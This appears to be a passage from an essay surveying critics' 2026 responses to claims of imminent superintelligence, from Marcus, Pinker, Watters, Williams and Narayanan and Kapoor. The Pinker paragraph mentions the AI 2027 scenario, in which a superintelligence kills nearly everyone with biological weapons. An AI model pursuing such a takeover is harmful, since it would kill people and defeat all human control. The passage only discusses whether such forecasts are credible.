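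Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 and thinks that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" have made the real problems worse. But he defends Coxon against personal attacks, values the resignation for showing how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and calls Coxon's account of the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". By the end of the month he was telling viewers that self-regulation was not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). He seems right to treat the companies' goal as a reason to regulate them without taking it as a reason to believe them.

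The psychologist Steven Pinker was sceptical of AI catastrophe in a 2018 book and remains so. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), he mocks the ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and points out that the scenario's most likely year was then about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. Scott Alexander had challenged him that autumn to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

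Some critics find even Narayanan and Kapoor too accommodating. In a talk in November, the education writer Audrey Watters rejected the word "normal" for AI altogether (Watters 2026, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*).

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Each claim includes both a direction of change and its speed. Narayanan accepts much of the direction but disputes the speed, while Newport and Bender reject the direction too, at least for language models. Williams thinks it is wrong to dismiss the whole outlook as the work of charlatans, partly because so many well-informed people take it seriously.

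None of these critics has said that the year's results changed their mind about whether superintelligence is near. Most of their statements were made before the Riemann hypothesis was settled in November, so they could not have taken it into account. But some of the critics have given outsiders something to check. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in 2025 that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed, and at the end of 2024 Marcus set ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027.
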